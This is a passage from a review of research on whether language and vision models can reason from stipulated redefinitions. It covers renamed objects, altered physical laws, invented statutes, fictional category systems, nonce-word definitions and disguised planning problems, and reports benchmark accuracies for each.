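All these tests keep a familiar name and change what it stands for, whereas *Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives familiar objects new names. It uses images of 30 familiar objects, 30 hybrids (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster) and 30 objects unlike anything real, and gives each object a made-up name. A chair, for example, is called a "blomwich".

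The researchers showed five image-reading models a picture with a new name, along with four similar-looking pictures with ordinary one-word captions. They then had each model fill in the caption for an altered version of the first picture. All five used the new name least often for familiar objects and most often for wholly invented ones. GPT-4o Mini favored the ordinary names particularly strongly. The researchers compare this pattern to children's reluctance to accept a second name for something they can already name.

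But "chair" is still a reasonable caption for a picture of a chair, even after a chair has been labelled "blomwich" once. The prompt didn't include an instruction to drop the old name, and the ordinary captions on the other pictures may have made the models more likely to keep it. The result is better evidence of a preference for old names than of an inability to use new ones.

A second task presented the name more clearly as a stipulation. The prompt began "Let's call the object in this image", followed by the nonce word, and asked the model to rate from 1 to 7 whether an altered picture could have the same name. The models' ratings were about the same for familiar and invented objects. Thirty people who did the same task were much stricter. When an object had lost parts or changed shape, their ratings often fell below 3, while most of the models' ratings stayed between 4 and 6.

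High ratings don't show that a model has learned the name, however. Qwen2-VL, one of the models tested, still gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases when given pairs of completely different objects. Agreeing that something may be called a blomwich is easier than using the word, and some models seem to agree too readily.

### Which failures remain in 2026

Most of these models are out of date. GPT-4's trouble with base 9 dates from 2023, and a current reasoning model, which can write out and check every carry, probably wouldn't still get most two-digit sums wrong. The perfect soccer scores came from reasoning models that are no longer new. For short problems that state a redefinition clearly, the failure now seems to be a limit of older and weaker models. The strongest models also now do well enough on Redefine that it is no longer generally true that greater size makes the failure worse.

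The finding that models only partly adjust to a stated scale is harder to dismiss, since the study appeared in September 2026 and even its strongest model was affected. The problem may have more to do with measuring things in images than with redefinition, but poor distance estimation alone wouldn't explain why accuracy peaks at the usual scale.

Current models also make mistakes when they aren't shown the new meaning. When Wu and Xiao withheld the definitions in their invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, GPT-6-astra showed the same pattern as DeepSeek V4 Flash, getting 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meanings. The model never received a stipulation, so these errors aren't failures to follow one.

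Missing definitions are a practical problem when models read contracts. In one contract that Wu and Xiao used, "Trademarks" means only the names in a particular list, and the distributor must report any unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When GPT-5.6-terra wasn't given this definition, it wrongly answered a question about whether the distributor had to report the use of a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly once it had the definition. Many systems give a model only a few passages from a long document. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

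Asking the model to define the term first helps little. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% of questions correctly with no definition and 97% when given the real one. When it wrote its own definition from general knowledge, it reached only 71%, because these definitions corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Its confidence didn't indicate which answers were correct either. For redefined common words, it was, if anything, slightly more confident when it was wrong.

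## Physical worlds with altered laws

A problem that sets π to 462 changes one number, which a model can copy from the prompt. A changed law of motion is harder to follow consistently, because nearly every calculation about a moving object depends on it. The question will also involve distances, times and falling stones, which usually appear with the real formulas in training text. A model that uses a real formula once can get the wrong answer, even if it follows the altered law everywhere else.

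### A world where force gives speed

Newton's second law is F = ma, or force equals mass times acceleration. A steady push therefore makes an object go faster and faster. Suppose a problem stipulates F = mv instead, where v is speed. A steady push now gives a steady speed, and the object stops as soon as the push does.

A steady force of 6 units pushes a 2-kilogram block along a frictionless track. In the altered world, where F = mv, one unit of force gives a 1-kilogram object a speed of 1 metre per second, so the block moves at 6 ÷ 2 = 3 metres per second from the first instant and covers 3*t* metres in *t* seconds. In Newton's world, where F = ma, one unit makes a 1-kilogram object 1 metre per second faster every second, so the block accelerates at 3 metres per second squared and, if it starts from rest, covers ½ × 3 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds.

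Under F = mv, everything falls at the same steady speed, because an object's weight is proportional to its mass. A fall from twice the height therefore takes twice as long. Under Newton's law it takes only √2 times as long, because the object speeds up on the way down.

| Question | F = mv | F = ma |
|---|---|---|
| How far has the block gone after 10 seconds? | 30 m | 150 m |
| How far after 20 seconds? | 60 m | 600 m |
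| What happens if the push then ends? | The block halts at once | It carries on at 60 m/s |
| How much longer is the fall from a tower twice as tall? | 2 times | 1.41 times |

A model can get this partly right. It might restate the rule that falling objects don't speed up but still multiply the time by 1.41, the factor for ordinary gravity. It would then correctly answer that the fall from the taller tower takes longer, but get the difference wrong. Asking only which fall takes longer would not reveal the mistake, since the answer is the same in both worlds.

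### Three worlds that models had to work out

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on this world and two others. The models had to infer each world's laws from ten or twelve observations in everyday language, for example that a block halts the instant someone stops pulling it.

The second world follows Aristotle's physics. Heavy things fall faster than light ones, a cart stops soon after its pusher lets go, and smoke rises without being pushed. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value each second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit.

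Each trial had four stages. The model inferred a set of rules from the observations, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, used them to predict new situations, and checked its work for mistakes. Every stage started in a fresh session, where the model saw only the text it had produced earlier. A trial passed if the model succeeded at the first three stages and got every prediction right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised and free of needless repetition.

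Each model had five trials in each world. The last two columns, counted from Zhang's trial-by-trial results, show how often a model with the right rules also made the right predictions.

| World | Trials passed | Trials with correct rules at both of the first two stages | Of these, trials with all predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 of 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Aristotle | 6 of 15 | 8 | 6 |
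| Decay World | 0 of 15 | 3 | 0 |

The first pass count understates how well the models did the physics. Three of GPT-5.5's trials failed only because its rules were badly organised, so the physics was right in nine of the 15 trials. Gemini failed the first stage in four of its five trials, which Zhang attributes to its bringing F = ma back in. But all its predictions were correct in three of those four trials, which is hard to explain if it was using F = ma. The first stage also failed any answer that contained a banned word such as "gravity" or "friction", even in a denial, so some of these failures may have been due to wording.

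The answer key for Aristotle's world is also open to objection. One question puts a feather in a chamber without air, and the key's correct answer is that the situation is impossible, because Aristotle thought a vacuum could not exist. None of the twelve observations mentions a vacuum. Claude failed one trial for predicting that the feather would fall straight down, which seems a fair conclusion from observations in which thicker substances slow things more.

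Gemini failed more clearly when it twice predicted that an arrow would drop straight down on leaving the bow, although one of the observations describes an arrow flying on for many paces. It more likely applied the rule about pushed carts too strictly than relied on Newton's physics, under which the arrow would also fly on. Zhang, however, lists the error among the ways in which Newton's physics leaked into the answers.

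### Right direction, wrong amount

Decay World produced the most interesting errors. Models made 60 numerical predictions across its 15 trials, and 37 were correct. The other 23 had the right direction of change but the wrong amount.

A pendulum that starts with a swing of 10 degrees should have a swing of 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.4 degrees, after 30 seconds. Zhang found that the models' most common error was to apply the decay to energy. A pendulum's energy is roughly proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy loses 1% a second, the swing loses only about half a percent, which gives 8.6 degrees. The same method happens to give the right answer for tea sealed in at 400 kelvin, because the tea's thermal energy is proportional to its temperature. Either way, the tea is at about 219 kelvin after a minute.

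An answer of 8.6 degrees only partly falls back on real physics, where an ideal pendulum would still be swinging through 10 degrees and perfectly insulated tea would still be at 400 kelvin. The models' answers included decay but used a relationship from real physics to calculate its rate. The models always got the direction of change right, but this is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all the observations described something shrinking, cooling or slowing down.

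The 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world contained no errors of this kind. Zhang attributes the difference to Decay World's requirement that one rule work across four areas of physics. The arithmetic may also matter, because every F = mv question that asked for a ratio had the answer two, which somebody might guess without knowing any physics, while nobody would guess a Decay World answer such as 0.99³⁰.

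The decay rule also can't hold for every measurable quantity. A pendulum bob's height above its lowest point depends on roughly the square of the swing, so when the swing loses 1%, the height loses about 2%. The same problem affects a question about a marble in orbit. In the answer key, the orbit's radius shrinks by 1% a second, from 1 metre to 0.55 metres in a minute. But in one of the observations, a sliding ball gradually loses speed. If the same steady slowing acts on the marble, and gravity is otherwise normal, the radius shrinks by about 2% a second, to 0.30 metres. The marble question, like the one about the two-gram anvil, therefore has more than one defensible answer, and some of the 23 answers counted as errors may be defensible too.

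The zero in the pass column partly reflects strict scoring. A model that gets 62% of its calculations right, as these did on average, would get four in a row right only about 14% of the time if its errors were independent. Five trials for each model are also too few to rank the models. GPT-5.5 passed four trials in Aristotle's world and Claude passed two, but that difference could easily be luck. Zhang presents the results only as a description of these 45 trials.

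A Claude model and a GPT model marked the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. In the first round that Zhang audited for each world, the person sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about Aristotle's world, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 about F = mv and 12 of 18 about Decay World. In Decay World, the GPT judge gave faulty grounds for 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts, sometimes citing a banned word that did not appear in the answer. The audit covered only disputes, so it would not have caught a mistake that both judges made. Two of the tested models also come from the same families as the judges. However, Zhang fixed the questions and marking criteria in advance and published all the answers, so anyone can check the verdicts.

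When the models reviewed their own work in the final stage, they usually failed to report their earlier mistakes. Among trials with a mistake in the first three stages, the model reported no earlier error in five of six for F = mv, seven of nine for Aristotle and 10 of 15 for Decay World.

### Stating a law and leaving it to be found

Zhang distinguishes between deducing what follows from an altered law and inferring the law from observations. The study mostly tests inference. Everything in Decay World decays at the same rate, but the model isn't told this and has to discover it. A model that fails to discover it therefore hasn't disregarded a stipulation.

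The prediction stage is closer to a test of stipulation, because the model works from rules already in its prompt. When those rules were correct, the model made only correct predictions in all nine trials in the F = mv world, but made at least one mistake in each of the three trials in Decay World. So these models could follow a simple law that contradicts real physics once they had it, but three trials are too few to establish much about the harder law in Decay World.

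In other tests of inference, a model can fail in many ways before it has a law to follow. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as a force that periodically reverses or particles that the model cannot see. The model is told in the prompt that the laws may differ from ours. It chooses where to place test particles, observes how they move, and submits an explanation along with a program that predicts their motion. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 21.7% and 36.4%, respectively. Both models had the most trouble with hidden structure, and Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimenting.

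In *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025), image-reading models saw videos of three example collisions that broke a real law, each with a question and its answer, and then had to predict the outcome of a new collision. In one group of examples, a moving object hits an identical one at rest and carries on without slowing. Most of the 13 open models, which are old by now, did worse when a law was altered than on ordinary collisions. The larger models did well on some of the altered laws, but they may not have relied on the videos. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with unrelated frames and kept the written questions and answers, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of the combinations of model and scenario. The models had apparently picked up the pattern of the answers, which can produce a correct prediction even if a model doesn't understand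 the law.

Newer models still find it difficult to infer altered laws. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models explore simulated rooms without a task or a hint. Most of the rooms had one altered law. In one room, a force drives a red ball northward, but pushing or throwing any object interrupts the force for a while. GPT-6-Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers asked GPT-6-Astra to find a law, told it that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the room, its rate rose to 28.6%. Its reports nearly always had good experimental support, but they often identified only part of the law.

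Knowledge of real physics can help in such tests. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid new variants of published formulas in simulators and had models recover them by choosing what to measure. The published formula alone earns 50 points out of 100, while GPT-6 averaged 72.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7. A model that remembers the published formula therefore has a head start, but it still has to discover the added terms. In a test of whether models reason from stipulated properties, however, the remembered formula usually gives the wrong answer.

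Success on these tests tells an evaluator more about whether a model can reason from stipulated laws than failure does. A model that infers a strange law and correctly predicts new cases from it can evidently follow such a law. A model that fails may only have run the wrong experiment and never inferred the law. An evaluator can find out whether it would have followed the law by stating the law in the prompt.

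*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) states its altered laws explicitly, but in only three questions. In one, gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and a planet moves to twice its distance from its star. The force falls to an eighth of its original strength, whereas under real gravity it would fall to a quarter. Many of the 18 models did well on the three questions, but none was perfect, and even some of the best tended to revert to real physics. This evidence is weak because the judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was also one of the 18 models, and because another question, about a laser pulse in a universe where light travels faster in stronger gravity, leaves much of its answer open.

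### A scale that models follow only partly

The videos in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* are a better test of a stated property because the researchers could vary the property continuously. A slope of 1 would mean that a model fully followed the stated scale. Four of the eight models had a median slope of about 0.7, and the other four had slopes between 0.83 and 0.94. The instructions told the models to trust the stated values even when they differed from typical ones, so the models had little reason to treat the unusual sizes as mistakes.

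Real-world associations seem to explain much of this. Across the models, the median slope was 0.42 for ordinary internet footage but 0.93 for clips with the background removed, which give fewer clues to objects' sizes. Most of the models also had slopes below 0.4 when they were given a speed or an acceleration and had to work out an object's size, the kind of fact a model is likely to have memorized.

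Some of the trouble is evidently also with handling units. The researchers rewrote the stated length in other units, for example 10 millimetres instead of 1 centimetre, which changes nothing about the scene. The two models they tested this way gave the same answer only 13% to 30% of the time, and 40% to 58% of their answers changed by more than a factor of two.

The same two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, usually got the relevant physics right. When the researchers asked by what factor an outcome would change if, for example, a sliding block were heavier, both models answered correctly in all 87 cases where the outcome would stay the same. When the researchers asked for the new distance in metres, the answers differed from the models' earlier ones by more than 10% in 95% of cases for Gemini and 77% for Qwen. The second question is harder because the model has to measure the scene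 from the video, but a model that predicts no change in distance could repeat its first answer.

The researchers address this problem with training that needs no correct answers. Suppose the prompt gives a ball's width as 6 centimetres, and the model estimates its speed at 30 centimetres per second, or five ball-widths per second. The training then changes the stated width to 120 centimetres and teaches the model to answer 600 centimetres per second, which is still five ball-widths per second. If the first estimate was wrong, the new target answer will be wrong by the same factor, but the model learns to scale its answer to the stated width.

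The researchers tried this on one small model, using simulated videos. Its slope rose from 0.66 to 0.94 on simulated videos of a kind it had not trained on. Ordinary training on the exact correct answers, always with the true scale in the prompt, made the same model more accurate at that scale but lowered its slope to 0.18. The model had apparently learned how fast such things usually move, so it had less need to read the scale.

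The remedy worked less well on the original set of videos, which includes real footage. The slope rose from 0.33 to 0.57 on that set, so a twentyfold increase in the stated scale would multiply the trained model's answer by about 5.5, compared with less than 3 before training.

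## Rules and categories written with invented words

Rolangs exist only in a statute that a computer program wrote for a test of GPT-3. The statute is probably the closest thing to Blackacre that anyone has given a language model. A question about rolangs has no familiar wrong answer, whereas a question about altered physics nearly always has one, because real blocks and pendulums behave in known ways.

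### The law of rolangs

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, tested whether GPT-3 could apply a statute to simple facts. They first used real US tax law, and its best score was 71% on 100 questions with two possible answers. But GPT-3 had evidently been trained on the tax code. Given the nine sections used in the test, it correctly identified the title and section number of eight. It also relied on its poor recall of the law. For example, it described a paragraph that covers children and their descendants as covering brothers and sisters.

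The researchers therefore wrote a program that produces new statutes. One of them contains three definitions:

- Section 1001(a): a rolang is any soultratessly or parkinse.
- Section 1001(b): a soultratessly is any oxideney or chastiles.
- Section 1001(c): a parkinse is any portle or frestes.

GPT-3 had to decide whether section 1001(b) applied to Alexis, who is a portle. The correct answer was no, because portles come under section 1001(c). GPT-3 went through all three definitions and then concluded that section 1001(b) applied to her because she was a portle.

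The program builds every statute by repeating one logical form, "any A is a B". A statute's width is the number of things listed under each term, and its depth is the number of levels of definition, so the rolang statute is two wide and two deep. The terms are either nonce words or codes such as "s88". Because the program makes up a new statute each time, GPT-3's training text can't have contained the statute or the answer. The statutes contain no exceptions or vague words, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly half the time.

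The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent on statutes with nonce words, first without examples and then with two worked examples in the prompt.

| Width | Depth | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78 | 100 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| 4 | 2 | 69 | 97 |
| 2 | 3 | 75 | 87 |
| 3 | 3 | 75 | 81 |

GPT-3 answered 6,537 of 9,000 questions correctly with the statutes and 6,562 when the researchers rewrote the definitions as numbered sentences, so legal drafting was not the problem. The strange words also made little difference, since GPT-3 scored about 73% on statutes with nonce words and 72% on those with codes.

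In problems with invented words, 2,204 of GPT-3's 2,272 errors were cases where it wrongly said that a provision applied. It almost never missed a provision that did apply, but when the correct answer was "no" it did little better than chance. GPT-3.5 had a similar bias towards calling nonsense syllogisms valid.

The wording of the question could make this worse. Accuracy fell from 74% to 54% when the researchers added "making her a rolang" to the question of whether the section applied to Alexis. Alexis is a rolang, but under a different section, 1001(c), so the added phrase was true even though the correct answer was "no".

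GPT-3 scored 100% on the simplest statutes after being shown two worked examples, one with each answer. It could evidently make the inference, and much of its earlier trouble had been in understanding the question. On deeper statutes it still made mistakes, such as reading section 1001(b)(2) when asked about section 1001(c)(2).

### Finding the right paragraph

These results are dated, since the version of GPT-3 is from 2022. The same researchers soon reused the statutes in an easier test, *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2024), in which a model only has to look things up, for example by quoting the text of a given paragraph or finding the paragraph that defines a term. GPT-4 still made mistakes. When asked where a short statute defined "roussiont", it answered section 5217(b) instead of 5217(c).

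Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% or 100% on all four look-up tasks when the statutes were short. GPT-4o scored 90% to 99% on short statutes, but 18% to 72% on statutes that filled most of a 128,000-token prompt. Both models may have seen the test questions, which had been online since November 2023. After fine-tuning on 9,900 examples of basic legal look-up, GPT-3.5 scored 98% on one of the four short-statute tasks and 100% on the other three.

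None of these tasks requires inference. A model that can't find section 1001(c) will get the question about Alexis wrong even if it reasons perfectly, so evaluators who use long invented statutes should test look-up separately.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also tested real statutes after making a small change, such as raising a number by one, so a model could fall back on the old text. In 1,000 prompts, GPT-4-turbo returned the old text 44 times, and three other models did so between 4 and 17 times. Quoting the wrong subsection was more common. But a lawyer who pastes in an amended law would hardly expect the model to quote the repealed version even once.

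### Altered tax law and imaginary countries

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) changes more of the law. It takes the tax questions that GPT-3 had struggled with and alters the numbers in the statutes, in the taxpayers' circumstances, or in both. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of 12 models answering directly.

| Question | Original | New circumstances | New law | Both new |
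|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement about an amount correct? | 93 | 83 | 83 | 78 |
| How much tax does this person owe? | 58 | 53 | 56 | 50 |

Changing a taxpayer's salary, which leaves the tax code as it was, lowered accuracy by at least as much as changing the law did. Remembering real tax law can't explain the drop from the salary change, so the drop under the new law may not mean that the models fell back on the real tax code.

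Kordjamshidi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the original questions, which have been online since 2020. They tested this by asking models to pick the original wording out of a set of paraphrases. After correcting for guessing, they estimated exposure at about 25% for GPT-4o and about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions stayed at 80% or 81% in all four versions, as one would expect if it had memorised little. Difficulty may also be part of the explanation, because the false statements in the versions with new circumstances differed from the correct amount by only 1% to 5%.

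The researchers also had the models translate each case into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and left the reasoning to a program. With this method, GPT-5 scored 95% on the yes-or-no questions in every version. The comparison favors this method because people had already translated the statutes.

Models fail differently when the new law isn't in the prompt. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on amendments passed after their training had ended. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome about 40% of the time, but never with correct legal reasoning. Most of the models' answers confidently applied the old law. That is a serious problem for a lawyer, but the models were given no stipulation to follow.

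For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts invent whole bodies of knowledge, including the legal system of a fictional country, with precedents. A model reads the material and decides cases under it. Other tasks involve new games, product manuals or experimental data. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved under 1%, so the answers can't have come from memory.

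These figures are much lower than those for invented statutes, but the tasks are also much harder. The material averages about 10,000 tokens, and each task has about 17 marking criteria. Some of the material was written to contradict real facts and some is entirely new, so an overall score can't show how often a model relied on prior knowledge instead of the material. Dou and colleagues found that models often failed because they ignored the material, and also attributed failures to weak reasoning over long texts and to not following instructions. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) later tested twelve methods for helping models with these tasks and found that they did little better than giving a model all the material.

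### Wumpuses and false cats

Invented law is usually a system of categories with section numbers attached. Without the numbers, it is easier to compare invented categories with real ones. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, did this with PrOntoQA, a test that asks a model to prove each answer. A short proof goes like this:

1. Fae is a cat.
2. Cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore.
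3. No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous.

This proof uses a true category system. A fictional system replaces the category names with invented words, so Fae might be a wumpus. A false system uses real words but connects them at random, which produces statements such as "All mammals are cats". Saparov and He varied the number of steps and the order of the premises, with 400 problems in each condition.

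The best version of GPT-3 was much more accurate with the true system than with the other two, and only slightly less accurate with the false system than with the fictional one. Knowing about cats therefore helped a great deal when the premises were true and did little harm when they were false, compared with having only invented words. An evaluator who compared only the true and false systems could easily have blamed the whole gap on false premises.

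GPT-3 could also skip steps in the true system. Its accuracy there was no lower on five-step problems than on three-step ones. With invented words, however, its accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance if the premises were given in the reverse of the order in which the proof used them.

Yet about 93% of the model's steps in the five-step fictional problems were valid. Its first mistake in a proof was usually a valid step that didn't lead toward the answer. For example, a model asked whether Fae is herbivorous might infer that Fae is a carnivore, then a mammal, then a vertebrate, without ever answering the question. Saparov and He call this a failure of proof planning. It can also happen with real words, but then the answer may already be in the model's training data.

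In a later test, invented words were harder than false statements. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) gave a modified PrOntoQA to Llama-2-7B, a small model, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. The model scored 52.5% with false statements and 35.9% with invented words. Familiar words may simply have been easier for it to keep apart.

### A verb called "plest"

The meaning of "wumpus" hardly matters in PrOntoQA, but in *WINODICT*, Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can use the meaning of an invented word. They started with sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The reader has to work out that "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators.

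The researchers replaced "feared" with "plested" and defined "to plest" as to be scared of something or want to avoid it. They did the same with 496 sentences from two older tests, Winograd and WinoGrande. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Google's largest PaLM model with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Key word | Help in the prompt | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | None | 95.6 | 85.8 |
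| Original word | Its definition | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| Nonce word | Synonyms | 88.4 | 78.2 |
| Nonce word | Definition | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| Different real word | New definition | 75.6 | 60.4 |
| Nonce word | None | 52.0 | 51.9 |

Replacing a word with a defined nonce word lowered accuracy by about 17 points on both tests. Most of this loss came from working with a definition, since PaLM did about ten points better when given synonyms instead. The unfamiliar word itself seems to have mattered less.

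Giving the new definition to an existing word lowered scores by a further three points on Winograd and eight on WinoGrande. Old meanings can explain only this further loss. Ten volunteers, who had no solved examples, scored 91.7% and 83.3% with the nonce words, so the sentences remained understandable. But PaLM is an old model, and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the two readings without letting it write anything first.

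### What "although" implies about wugs

A sentence can also reveal a property without stating it. If Lucy says, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes," then wugs are presumably leafy vegetables. The same follows if she says, "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes." The reader has to infer the property from the connective, the word that joins the two clauses.

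*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open models on 8,880 questions of this kind, where guessing would give 50%. Most models did better than chance with causal connectives like "because", but all were at about chance with "although", "even though" and similar words. The best model overall, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, scored above 75% on causal connectives but did no better than the others on "although".

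The researchers then replaced the wugs with real things, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Scores rose, especially for larger models, but "although" remained the hardest type. A model that knows mangos are fruits can answer without using the connective.

Some of the sentences with "although" are ambiguous. Brubaker and colleagues point out that someone who loves tall buildings can prefer Austin to New York even though Austin has tall buildings too. They tried to avoid such cases by choosing properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island. But "Although I love islands, I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh" could still mean that Wugsville is an island with fewer beaches. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

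### Rules with exceptions

In all these tests, a model can accept each statement without later having to give it up. But ordinary rules have exceptions, so a reader sometimes has to give up a conclusion that was correct earlier. Sadhu and colleagues built their test, DERELAB, around such cases.

Suppose a model is told that a zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. It should answer that the zibber is presumably made of titanium. If it is next told that the zibber is an exception to the rule, it should withdraw that answer. If it is then told that the zibber is red, its response should not change. DERELAB, a set of 900 conversations with 18,390 questions, includes chains of such general rules, and also hierarchies in which each kind of thing inherits properties from a broader kind unless some fact blocks them.

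The researchers tested nine models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, four Gemma 4 models, two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen3-32B, which they ran with and without extended reasoning. For cases where a model had just answered "yes", they compared its accuracy after a fact that supported this answer with its accuracy after one that undermined it. They call the gap confirmation bias. The table gives it in percentage points for some of the models.

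| Model | General rules | Hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |

Ten set-ups and two types of problem give 20 comparisons. The researchers could not calculate their measure of bias for one of them, because GPT-5-mini made no errors on supporting facts in hierarchies. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of the other 19, but its size varied. One of the 17 gaps was less than a point, while many were very large. GPT-5.1 was right only 3.5% of the time when a new fact undermined its conclusion about a general rule.

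A model's training text contains no information about what zibbers are made of. The properties have ordinary names, such as titanium, but real facts about titanium can't show whether a particular zibber is an exception. So a model can keep using an earlier stipulation, or its own conclusion from one, when no real-world association favours it. A wrong answer about an invented object therefore needs an explanation other than prior knowledge.

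The models may simply tend to answer "yes", as GPT-3 tended to answer that a section applied. A model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points in this test. Some models may also have answered "unknown" where the key required "no". That answer could be reasonable, because when a rule in the middle of a chain fails, the reason for expecting the final property disappears, but the object might have that property anyway. This doesn't account for the models that recognised a fact as weakening the conclusion and still answered "yes".

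There is also some direct evidence that models fail to revise their answers when they should. With general rules, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the cases where the correct answer changed. In branching hierarchies, it wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, compared with 36% for Llama 3.1 8B. Testing only irrelevant facts would have made GPT-5.1's tendency to keep its first answer look like good judgement.

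Extended reasoning nearly removed the problem for Qwen3-32B. With general rules, the model kept its first answer in 3% of the cases where it should have changed it, down from 48% without extended reasoning. But reasoning models don't all get the same benefit. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it had a gap of 67 points on general rules and almost none on hierarchies.

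## Planning problems with the names replaced

A new fact about a zibber sometimes makes an earlier conclusion false, but every action in a planning problem makes some facts true and others false. The problem gives a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and the planner has to find a sequence of those actions that leads from the start to the goal. A program can check the sequence by carrying it out, and any sequence that works counts as correct.

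Planning problems are also easy to disguise. According to *AIPS Competitions*, Drew McDermott wrote "mystery" problems with "semantically useless names" for a 1998 competition between planning programs. They were package-delivery problems in disguise. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which treats names as arbitrary labels, but it has made a large difference to most language models.

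### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a puzzle about lettered blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if it has nothing on top of it and is not in the hand. There are four actions:

- Pick up a clear block from the table, if the hand is empty.
- Put down the block in the hand on the table.
- Stack the block in the hand on a clear block.
- Unstack a clear block from the block beneath it, if the hand is empty.

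Mystery Blocksworld, part of a widely used set of tests called PlanBench, replaces the names of actions and facts with unrelated English words and keeps the rules. "Pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block on the table is "planet", a clear block is "province", a held block is "pain", and an empty hand is "harmony". A block on top of another "craves" it.

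With only the names replaced, the rule for picking up a block becomes a rule that a model may attack an object when province and planet are true of that object and harmony holds. Afterwards, pain is true of the object and the other three facts are false.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in both vocabularies. Block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have B on A and A on C.

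| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C |
| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A |
| 4 | Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
| 5 | Pick up B | Attack B |
| 6 | Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

No shorter plan exists in either vocabulary, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. Mistakes also correspond. A planner can't start by picking up A, because C is on top of it, and in the renamed version it can't start by attacking A, because A lacks the property "province".

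As with the swapped names in Python, the problem defines the new meanings exactly. But there is usually no fallback answer, because thinking about real attacks and feasts doesn't lead to any particular wrong plan. An evaluator therefore has to compare accuracy under different names instead of counting fallback answers.

The two prompts also differ in how they present the rules, though. The ordinary one explains them in conversational English, while the mystery one lists the facts that must hold before each action and the facts that change after it. It's hard to say which style is easier to follow. The renaming is also incomplete, since the objects are still called "Block A", "Block B" and so on.

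### The drop in accuracy

Kharlapenko and colleagues gave several models 300 four-block puzzles. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of some of these models when the puzzles used the original mystery names. The last three are reasoning models.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 38 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66 | 10 |
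| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 96 | 35 |

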